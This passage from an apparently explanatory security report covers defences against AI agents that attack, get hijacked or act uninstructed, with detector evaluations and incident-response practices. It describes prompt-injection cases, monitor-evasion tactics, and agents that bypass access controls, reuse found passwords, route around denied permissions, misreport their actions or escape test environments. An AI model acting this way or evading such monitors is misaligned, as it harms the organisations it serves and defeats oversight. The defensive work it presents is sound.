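| 4 | Network separation | Attacking agents; also limits damage from hijacked agents and uninstructed actions | Ordinary security |
| 5 | An identity for each agent | Hijacked agents, uninstructed actions, impersonation between agents | Old idea, new kind of account |
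| 6 | Least privilege | All four kinds | Old idea, new kind of account |
| 7 | A tested way to stop an agent | Hijacked agents, uninstructed actions, harm between agents | Partly new |
| 8 | Spending and rate limits | Hijacked agents, uninstructed actions, harm between agents | Old idea, new kind of account |
| 9 | Short-lived credentials | Attacking agents that steal keys, impersonation between agents | Old idea, new kind of account |
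| 10 | Human approval for irreversible actions | Hijacked agents, uninstructed actions, harm between agents | Partly new |

CISA doesn't rank its five measures, so this order is a judgement. The first four deal with routes that attackers are using now. Identity comes first among the agent controls because a company can't restrict or stop an agent it can't tell apart from its staff. Human approval comes last because it works only when the other controls have left people few decisions to make. But a company whose agent can already empty a bank account should restrict that agent today, even if many of its servers are unpatched.

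### Close the routes that attackers use

An attacking agent can't directly reach a system that isn't on the internet, whatever flaws the system has. The manufacturer could start by taking its old supplier portal offline, since ARTEX has done especially well against such neglected systems. If suppliers still need the portal, the company can accept connections only from known IP addresses, though this will inconvenience a supplier who moves office.

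Phishing-resistant sign-in uses a passkey or a hardware security key. The user's device checks the website's real address before it responds, so an attacker can't use a fake login page to collect anything reusable. Texted codes don't count as phishing-resistant because an employee can type one into a fake page. CISA also wants organisations to eliminate older sign-in methods, because an intruder can use whichever one still works. Organisations that make the change have to replace lost devices and deal with old software that doesn't support the new method.

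Patching comes third because even a fast patch leaves a gap. In its *Binding Operational Directive 26-04*, CISA (2026) requires US federal agencies to fix the riskiest flaws first and encourages other organisations to do the same. The deadlines range from 3 to 60 days, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, and depend on four questions:

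- Can outsiders reach the affected system?
- Is the flaw on CISA's list of those that attackers are known to exploit?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Would the attacker gain total control of the system or only partial control?

A team should probably answer yes to the third question more often than it used to, because agent toolkits exist to automate such steps. Three days is a long time when some intruders gain administrator access in under three hours. If the manufacturer can't patch its portal at once, it should take the portal offline until it can. A patch doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside, so for some flaws the directive also requires agencies to check whether someone broke in before the patch.

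The directive lets agencies postpone fixing low-risk flaws, some until the next major upgrade. This is hard to reconcile with the FBI's December advice to fix any flaw on a path to critical systems, even a minor one. A reasonable compromise is to use CISA's deadlines by default and fix a minor flaw sooner if it lies on a path to something valuable, such as the supplier records. The workload will grow in any case. The Record reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, has told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave" as AI uncovers old flaws in quick succession.

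Network separation limits the damage when an attack succeeds. The manufacturer would stop its supplier portal from connecting to payroll, the factory machines or the server that runs its purchasing agent. Staff then have to request each new connection, and a badly written rule can interrupt legitimate work.

### Decide which tasks an agent should have

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which ASD's ACSC and its five partner agencies published in May 2026, sorts the risks of running agents into five groups:

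- **Privilege:** the agent has more access than it needs, or someone steals its identity.
- **Design and configuration:** the company made an unsafe choice during set-up, such as adding an outside component without reviewing its access.
- **Behaviour:** the agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended, or an outsider manipulates it.
- **Structure:** connections between agents, tools and outside components allow one fault to spread.
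- **Accountability:** long chains of decisions and bulky logs make it hard to find out what caused an action.

One hijacking can involve several of these. For example, a hostile email that makes the purchasing agent change a supplier's bank details exploits both the agent's behaviour and its excessive privileges.

The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad access. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs an agent, because simplifying or dropping the task may be safer. By that standard, the manufacturer's agent does too much. It could only draft orders for a clerk to send, instead of sending them itself, which would keep much of the time saving and remove most of the danger.

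Many companies will find this advice too strict, and the agencies do not estimate how much less useful agents would be if companies followed it. The agencies describe approval procedures for high-stakes actions, so they evidently expect some organisations to let agents do more than the advice allows. They recommend that those organisations start by giving agents little access and extend it in stages.

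### Restrict the agent and be ready to stop it

For decades, companies have given software its own accounts, permissions and limits. AI agents make this harder because someone can persuade them to misuse their access.

#### Identity

Each agent should have its own account and cryptographic keys. The company keeps a registry of approved agents, and its systems refuse any agent or key that isn't in it. If the purchasing agent instead signs in as the head of purchasing, the company can't disable the agent without locking her out, and the logs don't show which of them placed an order.

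This adds little delay once it is running, but somebody has to keep the registry up to date. The standards for agent identity are also unfinished. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (NCCoE, 2026), from a centre within the US standards agency NIST, proposed adapting existing identity standards for AI agents. The proposal received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), and NIST is still collecting comments. A company should use the existing standards for now and expect to change its set-up later.

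#### Least privilege

Some permissions are much more dangerous together. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a June brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, highlights three: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate with outsiders. EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, depended on all three. One proposed rule is that no agent may have all three at once.

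The purchasing agent breaks this rule, so the manufacturer could split it in two. One agent would read suppliers' emails and fill in a form with a part number, a quantity and a price. The other would see the form and the company's confidential prices and place the orders, but would never read an email. A person would have to handle messages that don't fit the form, such as a supplier's suggestion of a substitute for a discontinued part. The split mainly prevents data theft. A hostile email could still lead the first agent to enter a false price, so the company would still need its fixed check on prices.

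The Forum distinguishes fixed controls like that check, which work the same way whatever the model has read, from probabilistic ones, such as software that flags likely injections. Probabilistic controls tend to interfere less with useful work but miss some attacks, so fixed controls are the better choice wherever a single mistake could be very damaging. Fixed controls take more upkeep, though. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing (running an agent in an isolated environment) as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability.

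#### A way to stop the agent

To stop an agent, the company has to disable its account, cancel its credentials and halt any jobs it has queued or passed to other agents, because a hijacked agent may ignore an instruction to stop. Staff should test this while the agent is working and check that its orders stop. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe systems that check an agent's permission once at start-up and then rely on the stored answer. Such a system could keep accepting orders from an agent the company had already disabled.

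The company also needs a way to work without the agent, or managers will hesitate to stop it. The manufacturer might keep a clerk who knows how to place orders by hand.

#### Spending and rate limits

The manufacturer already has a combined daily spending limit, and it can limit other actions in the same way. Suppose the agent normally looks up about 40 supplier records a day. With a limit of 100 a day, a hijacked agent would need 50 days to copy 5,000 records, which gives staff a good chance of noticing. But on an unusually busy day, the agent will stop partway through its work until someone raises the limit.

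#### Short-lived credentials

A stolen credential that works for a year is far more useful to an intruder than one that expires when the task ends. The agencies recommend issuing high-impact permissions only when the agent needs them and withdrawing them straight afterwards. But if the service that issues the credentials fails, every agent that depends on it stops too. The Forum adds that frequent renewal is awkward for recurring tasks, such as updating a calendar every day.

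Short-lived credentials alone are a weak defence against fast attackers. The FBI has seen ARTEX use newly discovered credentials quickly, and even fifteen minutes may be long enough to do damage. Each credential should therefore also permit only a narrow action, such as one order from one supplier. A hijacked agent is a different problem, because it can keep requesting new credentials until someone stops it.

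### Why approving every action fails

Having a person approve everything an agent does may be less safe than it seems, because people are unlikely to read the last request of the day as carefully as the first. If a company had 20 agents that each made 50 decisions a day, its staff would have 1,000 requests to review daily, which would take about four and a half hours at 16 seconds each.

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the company ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work and one prompt in each session was replaced with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

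Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only six that the check missed, so combining the two would have raised the total to 89.6%. These figures come from a company promoting the check, and it doesn't report how many harmless commands the check would have blocked. The testers also had less to lose than people working on their own projects. Still, the testers' poor result fits other evidence. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had set the agent to proceed without asking.

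An attacker can also exploit tired reviewers. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first 25 requests and then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further one, down to a minimum of 20%. Sending every action to this reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 42% when the system sent only 64% of actions. If the system referred most routine actions to the reviewer, an attacker who hid one malicious action among 50 harmless ones succeeded 40% of the time. Turan assumed the pattern of fatigue rather than measuring it, so the exact percentages mean little, but the decline that Anthropic measured suggests the general problem is real.

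### Choose the actions that need a person

The agencies advise classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. They also say that the system's designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, since an agent that made this decision could exempt itself. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of software developers, likewise suggests different rules for different levels of risk. For the purchasing agent, the rules might be:

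| Rule | Actions |
|---|---|
| Go ahead | Read a price list, draft an order |
| Go ahead within fixed limits | Reorder a usual part at the usual price |
| Ask a person | Place a first order with a new supplier, pay a deposit |
| Never | Change its own permissions or a supplier's bank details |

If this leaves five requests a day, a reviewer can spend five minutes on each and finish in 25 minutes. The company can reduce the number of requests further by making actions reversible. For example, it could hold every payment to a new account for a day so that someone can cancel a bad one.

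The reviewer also needs the right information to judge a request. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. Hidden text in a vendor's note makes the agent copy the full invoice data into a file, and the agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The request looks harmless because the auditor is an approved recipient. The reviewer can see the problem only by learning where the file's contents came from.

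Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers judge such requests, half of them unsafe, on one of four screens.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The action, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
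| The same information, plus a statement of the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

More information clearly helped. The statement of consequences may also have helped, but the difference between the last two screens could be due to chance. Even with the best screen, the volunteers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. Real reviewers may do worse, since the volunteers made only 12 decisions each and knew that judging requests was their whole task. Approval should therefore back up the fixed limits rather than replace them.

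People may review a plan more carefully than a single step. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of individual permission requests, although some of those rejections surely reflect taste rather than caution. The manufacturer could have a buyer approve the week's purchasing plan and let the agent carry out the routine parts.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) notes that agents look for alternative paths when someone denies a permission, so a refusal also has to cover the aim of the request. If a buyer rejects an order because the company doesn't need the parts, the agent shouldn't be able to get them by splitting the order into smaller ones.

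### Who is responsible for each control

The manufacturer rents its model, so it can't apply all of these controls itself. The Frontier Model Forum divides the work as follows:

- Developers train the model to resist hostile instructions, assess its general risks and help the companies that use it to add safeguards.
- Deployers, which serve the agent to users, isolate it, restrict its access, check its inputs and outputs, and monitor it.
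- Providers of tools and supporting software supply components that developers and deployers can build into their agents.
- Third parties, such as a merchant whose website the agent visits, may be able to detect what the agent has authority to do.
- Users choose the tasks and grant or withdraw permissions.

The manufacturer is both a deployer and a user. The Forum represents developers, which benefit when customers accept more responsibility. Still, the division of responsibility is mostly sensible, because only the manufacturer can decide what its agent may spend. The manufacturer has less control over how well the model resists prompt injection, so it should ask the developer for test results before buying.

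### What three organisations need

Responsibilities also depend on the organisation's size and work. The table applies the same ten protections to three very different cases.

| Organisation | Must own | Can buy | Can share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small water utility | Decisions about what connects to the treatment controls; the ability to run the plant by hand | Patching, sign-in and monitoring | A security specialist, with neighbouring utilities |
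| Bank | Agent permissions, payment limits, approval rules and the means to stop an agent | Models, sign-in systems and injection filters | Warnings about compromised agents; rules for holding payments |
| Company that trains frontier models | Isolation of models in training, their credentials and the means to shut them down | Ordinary security products and outside testing | Incident reports and safety methods |

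A small water utility may have only one person looking after its computers, so it has to buy most of its protection. When choosing a provider, it could insist on one that meets the new vulnerability rules from FedRAMP (2026), the US programme that approves cloud services for federal use. The rules are mandatory from 7 December, to match CISA's directive. The utility should also limit the provider's access, because attackers can get in through a provider, as the ConnectWise compromise showed. If the utility uses an agent at all, the agent could draft letters about bills but should not adjust chemical doses.

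A bank can afford all ten protections, but making payments goes well beyond the low-risk tasks covered by the agencies' advice. The bank should therefore be able to justify each permission it gives an agent and prove that the limits on the agent work. It also has to deal with its customers' agents, which it can't inspect or disable. It can only control what they may do with an account, for example by setting a lower payment limit for agents than for customers.

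A company that trains frontier models can buy ordinary security products, but a model in training may be more capable than anything the suppliers have tested them against. NIST, NSA and CISA wrote their ten voluntary practices mainly for such companies. The practices include protecting the monitoring systems, since an agent might interfere with them. After an incident, the company should also verify and strengthen containment before letting the agent resume, even if that delays an expensive training run.

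## Can monitoring catch an agent attack in time?

Limits on access reduce the damage an attack can do, but staff still have to notice the attack to end it. An organisation has to monitor its network activity for attacks by outside agents, and its own agents for signs that someone has hijacked them or that they are doing something nobody asked for. Problems with its own agents are harder to notice because those agents have valid accounts and their assigned work explains most of what they do.

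### Spotting an outside agent

CISA advises organisations to watch for three signs of an agent-driven intrusion: bursts of activity, disabled security tools, and outgoing traffic that is unusual for that system. The manufacturer's supplier portal, for example, normally sends web pages to suppliers. If it starts uploading gigabytes to an unfamiliar server at night, someone may be stealing data.

Bursts of activity are currently the easiest sign to spot. Huntress' *ARTEX Intrusions* describes attackers running more than 270 commands in an hour, or about one every 13 seconds. The FBI reports that ARTEX users listed over 110,000 entries in a directory of accounts and machines, and tested what stolen cloud credentials could do with checks that took less than a second each. Huntress sells monitoring, so it has an interest in presenting these intrusions as detectable. But Martin says the NCSC, which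 has nothing to sell, also considers the current toolkits noisy and easy to detect.

Suppose the manufacturer sets an alarm for any account that runs more than 100 commands in an hour. At Huntress's rate, the alarm would go off after about 22 minutes. That is early enough for a three-hour intrusion, but Zorz warns that some intrusions go from first foothold to data theft in minutes. An attacker who knew about the limit could stay at 90 commands an hour, but would then need three hours to run 270 commands, which would still give defenders more time. The alarm would also go off falsely, because backup software and administrators' scripts run many commands too.

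Disabled security tools are a clear warning, but an attacker may instead avoid machines that have them. The FBI found that ARTEX users had checked which Windows machines lacked a common security product. If the manufacturer has this software on 95% of its machines, an intruder may stay on the other 5%, where only network records would show its activity.

Those records should cover sign-ins, commands, changes to accounts and permissions, the state of security software, and network connections. CISA recommends sending the logs to a separate central system that staff monitor and protect from tampering. An intruder with administrator access to one machine then can't erase the only copy. An investigator can start with the suspicious upload, find the account that started it, see when that account gained its permissions, and trace its activity back to the first sign-in. The machines' clocks must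 agree, because a difference of a few minutes could put dozens of commands in the wrong order.

### Will attacking agents stay noisy?

In May 2026, before the autumn's wave of attacks, Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) wrote in a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy that they expected attacking agents to be hard to detect. Much security software looks for signatures, such as code from an earlier attack, but an agent can write new code each time. In 2025 Google found malware designed to have a language model rewrite its entire code every hour. Agents could also keep their activity below the level that triggers alarms, or use the same tools as a company's own IT agents.

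The toolkits that spread in the autumn have mostly been easy to detect. However, defenders know most about the intrusions they notice, so stealthy ones may be missing from the record.

Attackers can also divide their work between AI providers so that no provider sees the whole operation. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite an experiment in which a combination of two models produced malicious code 43% of the time, compared with 3% when the models worked separately. They propose an exchange where AI companies, cloud providers and others would share warnings.

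#### Delay, defend, detect, disrupt

The same report sorts defences against attacking agents into four layers. The last column applies them to the manufacturer.

| Layer | Aim | What the manufacturer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Slow the spread of dangerous AI tools | Almost nothing |
| Defend | Harden targets and reduce what attackers can reach | Take the old supplier portal offline |
| Detect | Identify the activity of attacking agents | Collect logs and set alarms |
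| Disrupt | Impose costs on attackers and neutralise their agents | Report the attacker's servers to the police and the hosting company |

Mittelsteadt and colleagues want governments and companies to prioritise detection more. Defenders need it to sort out intrusions and to find the servers they want to disrupt, and governments need it to learn how large the threat is. They also cite modelling by Lohn in which modest improvements in detection sharply reduce attackers' chances of success, because an attacker who has to get through several layers of defence, and retry after failures, risks exposure each time.

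A simple example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose an attack takes 32 steps, like the one in AISI's simulated network The Last Ones, and each step has a 5% chance of exposing the attacker. The attacker then has a 19% chance of finishing unnoticed. If the chance of exposure rises to 10% per step, that falls to 3%:

$$0.95^{32} \approx 0.19, \qquad 0.90^{32} \approx 0.03.$$

This assumes that the steps are independent and that detecting an attack ends it. If nobody acts on the alert for an hour, many of the remaining steps may already be complete. Zorz reports that Florian Roth of Nextron Systems therefore favours "defensive minimalism", cutting what attackers can reach to the minimum people need for their work. Roth's advice is probably better for a manufacturer with nobody on duty at night, because nobody has to watch a portal that is offline. The case for putting detection first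 is stronger for governments, which can't judge the threat without better data.

### What to record about an organisation's own agents

Network logs show that the purchasing agent connected to the purchasing system, which it does all day, but not why it changed a supplier's bank details. To find out why, the company needs a record of the agent's work.

| Record | What it should contain | What investigators can learn |
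|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The full text of every email, document and web page the agent read, including hidden text | Where a hostile instruction came from |
| Tool calls | The tool, the exact values the agent entered, the result and the time | What the agent did |
| Credentials | The account or key the agent used, and who authorised the task | Which permission made the action possible |
| Messages | Everything the agent exchanged with people and other agents | Whether the problem spread |
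| Memory changes | The old text, the new text and its source | Why the agent acted on something it read earlier |
| Set-up | The model version, instructions and permissions at the time | Whether a recent change caused the problem |

Suppose the manufacturer discovers that it has paid an attacker €3,000 for a routine order. An investigator could work backwards:

1. The payment record shows an account number that doesn't match the supplier's old invoices.
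2. The supplier record shows that the purchasing agent changed the number a week before the order.
3. The tool calls identify the session in which it made the change.
4. The inputs for that session include an email with a hidden instruction.
5. A search for the same text in other sessions shows whether the agent changed any other suppliers' details.

If the agent had saved the hostile email's instruction in its memory on Monday and acted on it on Friday, the email would not appear in Friday's inputs. The investigator would need the record of memory changes to trace the instruction back to Monday's email. If no hostile text turns up, the agent may have acted without being instructed to. The tool calls might then show that a login was refused and that the agent searched old emails for a password. The agent's own explanation is only a clue, since agents can give false accounts of what they did.

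The company has to keep these records longer than an attack can lie dormant. If it deleted them after three days, it couldn't trace a change made a week before the order. But complete records contain confidential prices and personal data, so they need at least as much protection as the inbox they came from.

Records are harder to connect when agents from several companies are involved. Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose a persistent identifier that each agent would present to the services it uses. The identifier could list the underlying model, the agent's declared permissions and the person or organisation responsible for it, and link the agent to any others that delegated work to it. The manufacturer and a freight broker could then match their logs. But attackers who run their own models will mostly have no identifier. The idea also depends on wide adoption, so Mittelsteadt and colleagues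 suggest starting with critical infrastructure.

### Fixed rules and decoys

Fixed rules are the simplest way to search these records for trouble. The manufacturer could raise an alarm whenever the purchasing agent changes bank details or reads more than 100 supplier records in a day. Such rules are cheap and fast, and a cleverly worded email can't stop them from raising an alarm. However, they cover only what somebody anticipated. Lazer, Aryal and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity*, note that static rules work poorly when workloads and attacks keep changing. One system they describe, Argos, uses a language model to write rules that people can read and check, which makes updates easier and keeps the reasons for an alarm visible.

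The monitor should also run where the agent cannot switch it off, because a hijacked agent may try. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) tested a rule-based monitor that runs separately from the agent's own programs. The monitor failed to recognise some attempts to disable it, but none succeeded because the agent had no way to stop it. Outside testing has found gaps even in a leading AI laboratory's monitoring of its own agents.

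A decoy is something with no legitimate use, such as a fake server or password, so any attempt to use it is suspicious. Mittelsteadt and colleagues recommend decoys tailored to attacking agents, partly to learn how those agents behave. The NCSC says the current toolkits search exhaustively, which should make them more likely than a selective human intruder to find a decoy.

Decoys can also reveal problems with an organisation's own agents. The manufacturer might leave a fake supplier-portal password in an old email. The purchasing agent never needs it, so a login attempt with that password would mean someone had hijacked the agent or it was looking for a way round an obstacle. But a hijacked agent that changes bank details with its ordinary tools would never touch the decoy. Staff also have to keep decoys believable and stop routine security scans from setting them off.

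### How well do trained detectors and reviewing models work?

Rules and decoys miss attacks that look like ordinary work. Some detectors therefore compare an agent's session with earlier ones, while others have a second language model judge the agent's actions. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) tested both kinds on AgentDrift, a collection of artificial agent sessions from email, banking, web browsing, programming and medicine.

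The trained detectors learned from labelled examples of normal and hijacked sessions. The reviewing model used Meta's AlignmentCheck, which gives a language model the user's original request and the steps the agent has taken so far. The model then judges whether the newest step serves a purpose the user never asked for. The table shows the results, assuming attackers hijack 20 of every 1,000 sessions.

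| Detector | Hijacked sessions caught | Harmless sessions flagged | Alerts per 1,000 sessions | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on general behaviour, such as the number of tool calls | 79.5% | 28.4% | 294 | 5.4% |
| Trained on behaviour and choice of tools | 77.1% | 19.2% | 203 | 7.6% |
| Trained on behaviour and the order of tool calls | 68.2% | 4.5% | 58 | 23.8% |
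| Trained on the full text | 76.3% | 0% | 15 | 100% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | 84.7% | 22.1% | 233 | 7.3% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 87.4% | 31.3% | 324 | 5.4% |

The perfect score in the last column is misleading. AgentDrift's artificial sessions contain giveaways that have nothing to do with hijacking. For example, the text "2026" appears in 74% of benign training sessions but under 5% of attacked ones. Abbasi and colleagues then tried the AgentDrift-trained detectors on AgentDojo, a benchmark with recorded runs of real models, and none could tell hijacked sessions from benign ones better than chance.

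AlignmentCheck, which needs no training on either benchmark, did much better on AgentDojo. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it caught 88.3% of hijacked sessions and flagged 3.8% of benign ones. If attackers hijacked 2% of sessions, about 32% of its alerts would be real (plausible range 20% to 59%). With the same model, it caught only 5.4% on AgentDrift, so a published figure is weak evidence of how it would perform at the manufacturer. Meta had also evaluated AlignmentCheck on AgentDojo before, which may make the AgentDojo result look better than it should.

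This kind of monitor looks for goals the user didn't set, so it may also miss rule-breaking that serves the user's goal. When the OpenAI model bypassed a government website's access controls, it was trying to get the hospital data its task required. A purchasing agent that splits a €7,000 order in two is also pursuing the company's goal. AlignmentCheck might approve both actions, but fixed rules about refused logins and total spending would catch them.

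#### When the agent or the attacker changes

Trained detectors can also raise many more false alarms when an agent gets new tools. Abbasi and colleagues simulated this by hiding all the tool names, and the detector that used the order of tool calls flagged 74% of harmless sessions, up from 4.5%. Hiding some of the names during training kept the false-alarm rate at 7% or less. The manufacturer should recheck this rate whenever it gives the purchasing agent a new tool.

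Attackers can also exploit the features a detector relies on. Several of the trained detectors relied partly on the length of the text the agent read, which the attacker can control. When the researchers lengthened the hostile text, the detector that used behaviour and choice of tools caught 3% of hijacked sessions, down from 77%. They didn't check whether the longer text would still hijack an agent. Only one of the eleven earlier evaluations they reviewed had tested attackers who adapt to the detector.

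#### Looking inside the model

Some detectors examine the model's internal activity instead of its actions. In *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* (2026), a detector trained on the internal activity of a small model, Qwen3-8B, caught 97.39% of hijackings with a false-alarm rate of 5%. On LLaMA3-8B, a trained detector caught 98.68%, while an untrained method that only measured similarity caught 36.96%.

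These are the highest detection rates among the methods that don't read the text, but a company that rents its model usually can't see the model's internal activity, so it would have to rely on the vendor to run such a detector. A 5% false-alarm rate is also too high for many uses. If attackers hijacked 2% of sessions, only about 28% of alerts would be real, and the true rate of attacks is probably much lower than 2%.

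### Why most alerts are false

The share of alerts that are real depends on how common attacks are, as well as on the detector. Abbasi and colleagues note that Axelsson described this base-rate problem for ordinary intrusion detection in 2000. If $p$ is the share of actions that are malicious, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, then

$$\text{share of alerts that are real} = \frac{p\,d}{p\,d + (1-p)\,f}.$$

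Suppose a large company's agents take a million actions a day, of which 10 are malicious. Its monitor detects 95% of malicious actions and raises a false alarm on only 0.1% of harmless ones, which is far better than most of the detectors above. It still produces about 1,000 false alerts and 9.5 real ones a day, so under 1% of its alerts are real. At 15 minutes per alert, the company would need about 32 analysts working eight-hour shifts on nothing else.

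Suppose the company adds a second check that looks only at the alerts and keeps 90% of the real ones and 5% of the false ones.

| Per day | First check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Real alerts | 9.5 | 8.55 |
| False alarms | 1,000 | 50 |
| Total alerts | About 1,010 | About 59 |
| Share that are real | 0.9% | 15% |
| Time to review them | 252 hours | 15 hours |
| Malicious actions caught | 95% | 85.5% |

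Two analysts could review these alerts, but the company would miss almost three times as many malicious actions. That may matter less if an attack consists of several actions, because catching one early can be enough. If the monitor's errors were independent, an attack with three malicious actions would go entirely undetected only 0.3% of the time. But a monitor that misses one action may well miss the next for the same reason.

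The second check may also be less accurate in practice than in this example. It receives only actions that the first check got wrong, which are harder to judge. In Abbasi and colleagues' tests, the detector that used behaviour and choice of tools flagged 12% of ordinary sessions but 39% of harmless sessions designed to be difficult. The company should therefore measure the second check's accuracy on real alerts rather than on a random sample of actions.

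Another AI agent could do the second check. Mittelsteadt and colleagues recommend developing AI tools to sort alerts, and Lazer and colleagues describe agents that fetch more logs and look at related accounts when something seems wrong. This could save analysts much of the 15 minutes. But the same hidden instruction can also mislead a reviewing agent, so it should not be able to delete alerts, and people should regularly review a sample of those it dismisses.

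A smaller company has the same problem in a milder form. If the manufacturer had 20 agents that each made 50 decisions a day, the same monitor would raise about one false alarm a day. With the same share of malicious actions, a real attack would occur about once every 100 days. One employee could check the alerts, but after 100 false alarms they might dismiss the real one without much thought. The company can counter this by staging test attacks and checking whether the employee notices them.

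### Checking actions before they happen

An accurate alert can still come too late to prevent a loss. Abbasi and colleagues' detectors scored sessions after they had finished, so the detection rates above don't measure how many losses the detectors would have prevented. If the purchasing agent were hijacked, a payment might already have left the account by the time such a detector raised an alert.

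A monitor can instead pause a suspicious action until someone checks it. With a 0.1% false-alarm rate, an agent that makes 50 decisions a day would be paused unnecessarily about once every 20 days, which most companies could tolerate. The large company would have 1,000 unnecessary pauses a day, and its staff would probably soon start approving actions without checking them.

The large company can avoid most of these pauses by checking only the actions that could do serious harm. Suppose 10,000 of its million daily actions move money, change permissions or send data outside, and all 10 malicious actions are among them. The same monitor would then raise about 10 false alerts and 9.5 real ones a day, so almost half of the alerts would be real. Narrowing what the monitor checks improves the result far more than adding the second check did, and the company still catches 95% of the malicious actions.

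Some malicious actions will fall outside the 10,000, because a hijacking can begin with something as minor as a false note in an agent's memory. The company can review actions outside the 10,000 more slowly, provided that it finds any such note before the agent acts on it. Delays built into the business allow more time for this. If the manufacturer holds payments to new accounts for a day, a monitor that takes six hours to detect changed bank details is fast enough, as long as someone is there to cancel the payment.

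## How should an organisation prepare for an agent incident?

Someone can cancel a fraudulent payment only if they know how and have permission. Incident response is the prepared work of detecting, containing, investigating, repairing and reporting a security incident. The stages are the same for every agent incident, but the work in each depends on where the harm came from.

| Stage | Attacking agent | Hijacked agent | Uninstructed action |
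|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Authorise staff to isolate machines and accounts | List everything the agent can sign in to | Make the same list, and write down what the agent must not do |
| Detection | Look for bursts of commands | Look for hostile text the agent read | Look for an obstacle the agent met, such as a refused login |
| Response | Isolate what the intruder controls | Stop the agent and quarantine the text | Stop the agent and any others with the same set-up |
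| Recovery | Remove the intruder's accounts and fix the flaw | Clean the agent's memory and close the route | Change the task, the permissions or the model |
| Reporting | Tell the police and the national cyber agency | Also warn whoever's account sent the text | Tell the owner of any system the agent entered, and the model's developer |

Harm between agents can start in any of these ways, and it adds other companies to every stage.

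### The October 2026 practices

NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for agent incidents on 16 October 2026. That summer, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies had said their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations, according to *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026). The last column of the table below applies each practice to the manufacturer with the purchasing agent.

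| Stage | Practice | What the manufacturer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls | Let the agent contact only approved websites |
| Prepare | 2. Make staff and the organisation ready | Define what counts as an incident, run drills and give suppliers a way to report problems |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity | Set an alarm for changed bank details |
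| Detect | 4. Check and secure the monitors | Stage a test attack and see whether the alarm goes off |
| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence | Save the agent's prompts and memory |
| Respond | 6. Shut down the undesired activity | Disable the agent's account and scheduled tasks |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before the agent resumes | Retest the agent and lower its limits |
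| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties | Phone the supplier |
| Report | 9. Notify government | Contact the national cyber agency |
| Report | 10. Share information publicly | Publish a short account of what went wrong |

The agencies define a control incident as an agent taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. A near-miss is an event that stops short of this but presents a foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

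Suppose the purchasing agent can't get into a supplier's portal. If it signs in with a colleague's password from an old email, that is a control incident. If it finds the password and plans to use it, but a monitor pauses it, that is a near-miss. If it uses the password because an adversary hid an instruction to do so in an email, the agencies would not treat its action as the primary cause of a control incident.

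A control incident can be an unauthorised payment or message, or the misuse of physical machinery. It need not involve hacking or affect anyone outside the company. The definition in the practices is better to use than the description in the NSA's press release (2026), which refers to actions with "real-world impacts" and could lead a company to ignore early cases that did no harm.

#### What victims get

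The agencies wrote the practices mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. They say the practices may also apply to companies that deploy such agents, and the NSA encourages every organisation that uses them to adopt the practices. Some practices, such as watching for agents that copy model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), have little relevance to a manufacturer that rents its model. But every company can assume, as the agencies do, that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations.

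Ariel Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the practices leave victims "dangerously exposed". The criticism is fair, because although the practices cover coordination with affected parties and a channel for outside reports, both are instructions to the organisation whose agent caused the harm. A victim still has to work out what to ask for. Ordinary incident guidance helps only partly, because it is written for attacks by a hostile intruder who won't cooperate, whereas an AI company whose model broke in by accident can hand over a record of what the model did.

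A readiness checklist by SANS, a security training organisation, asks whether a company's plan covers a breach caused by a vendor's internal test, including whom to call, what to request and what the company owes its customers. The manufacturer could decide now to request:

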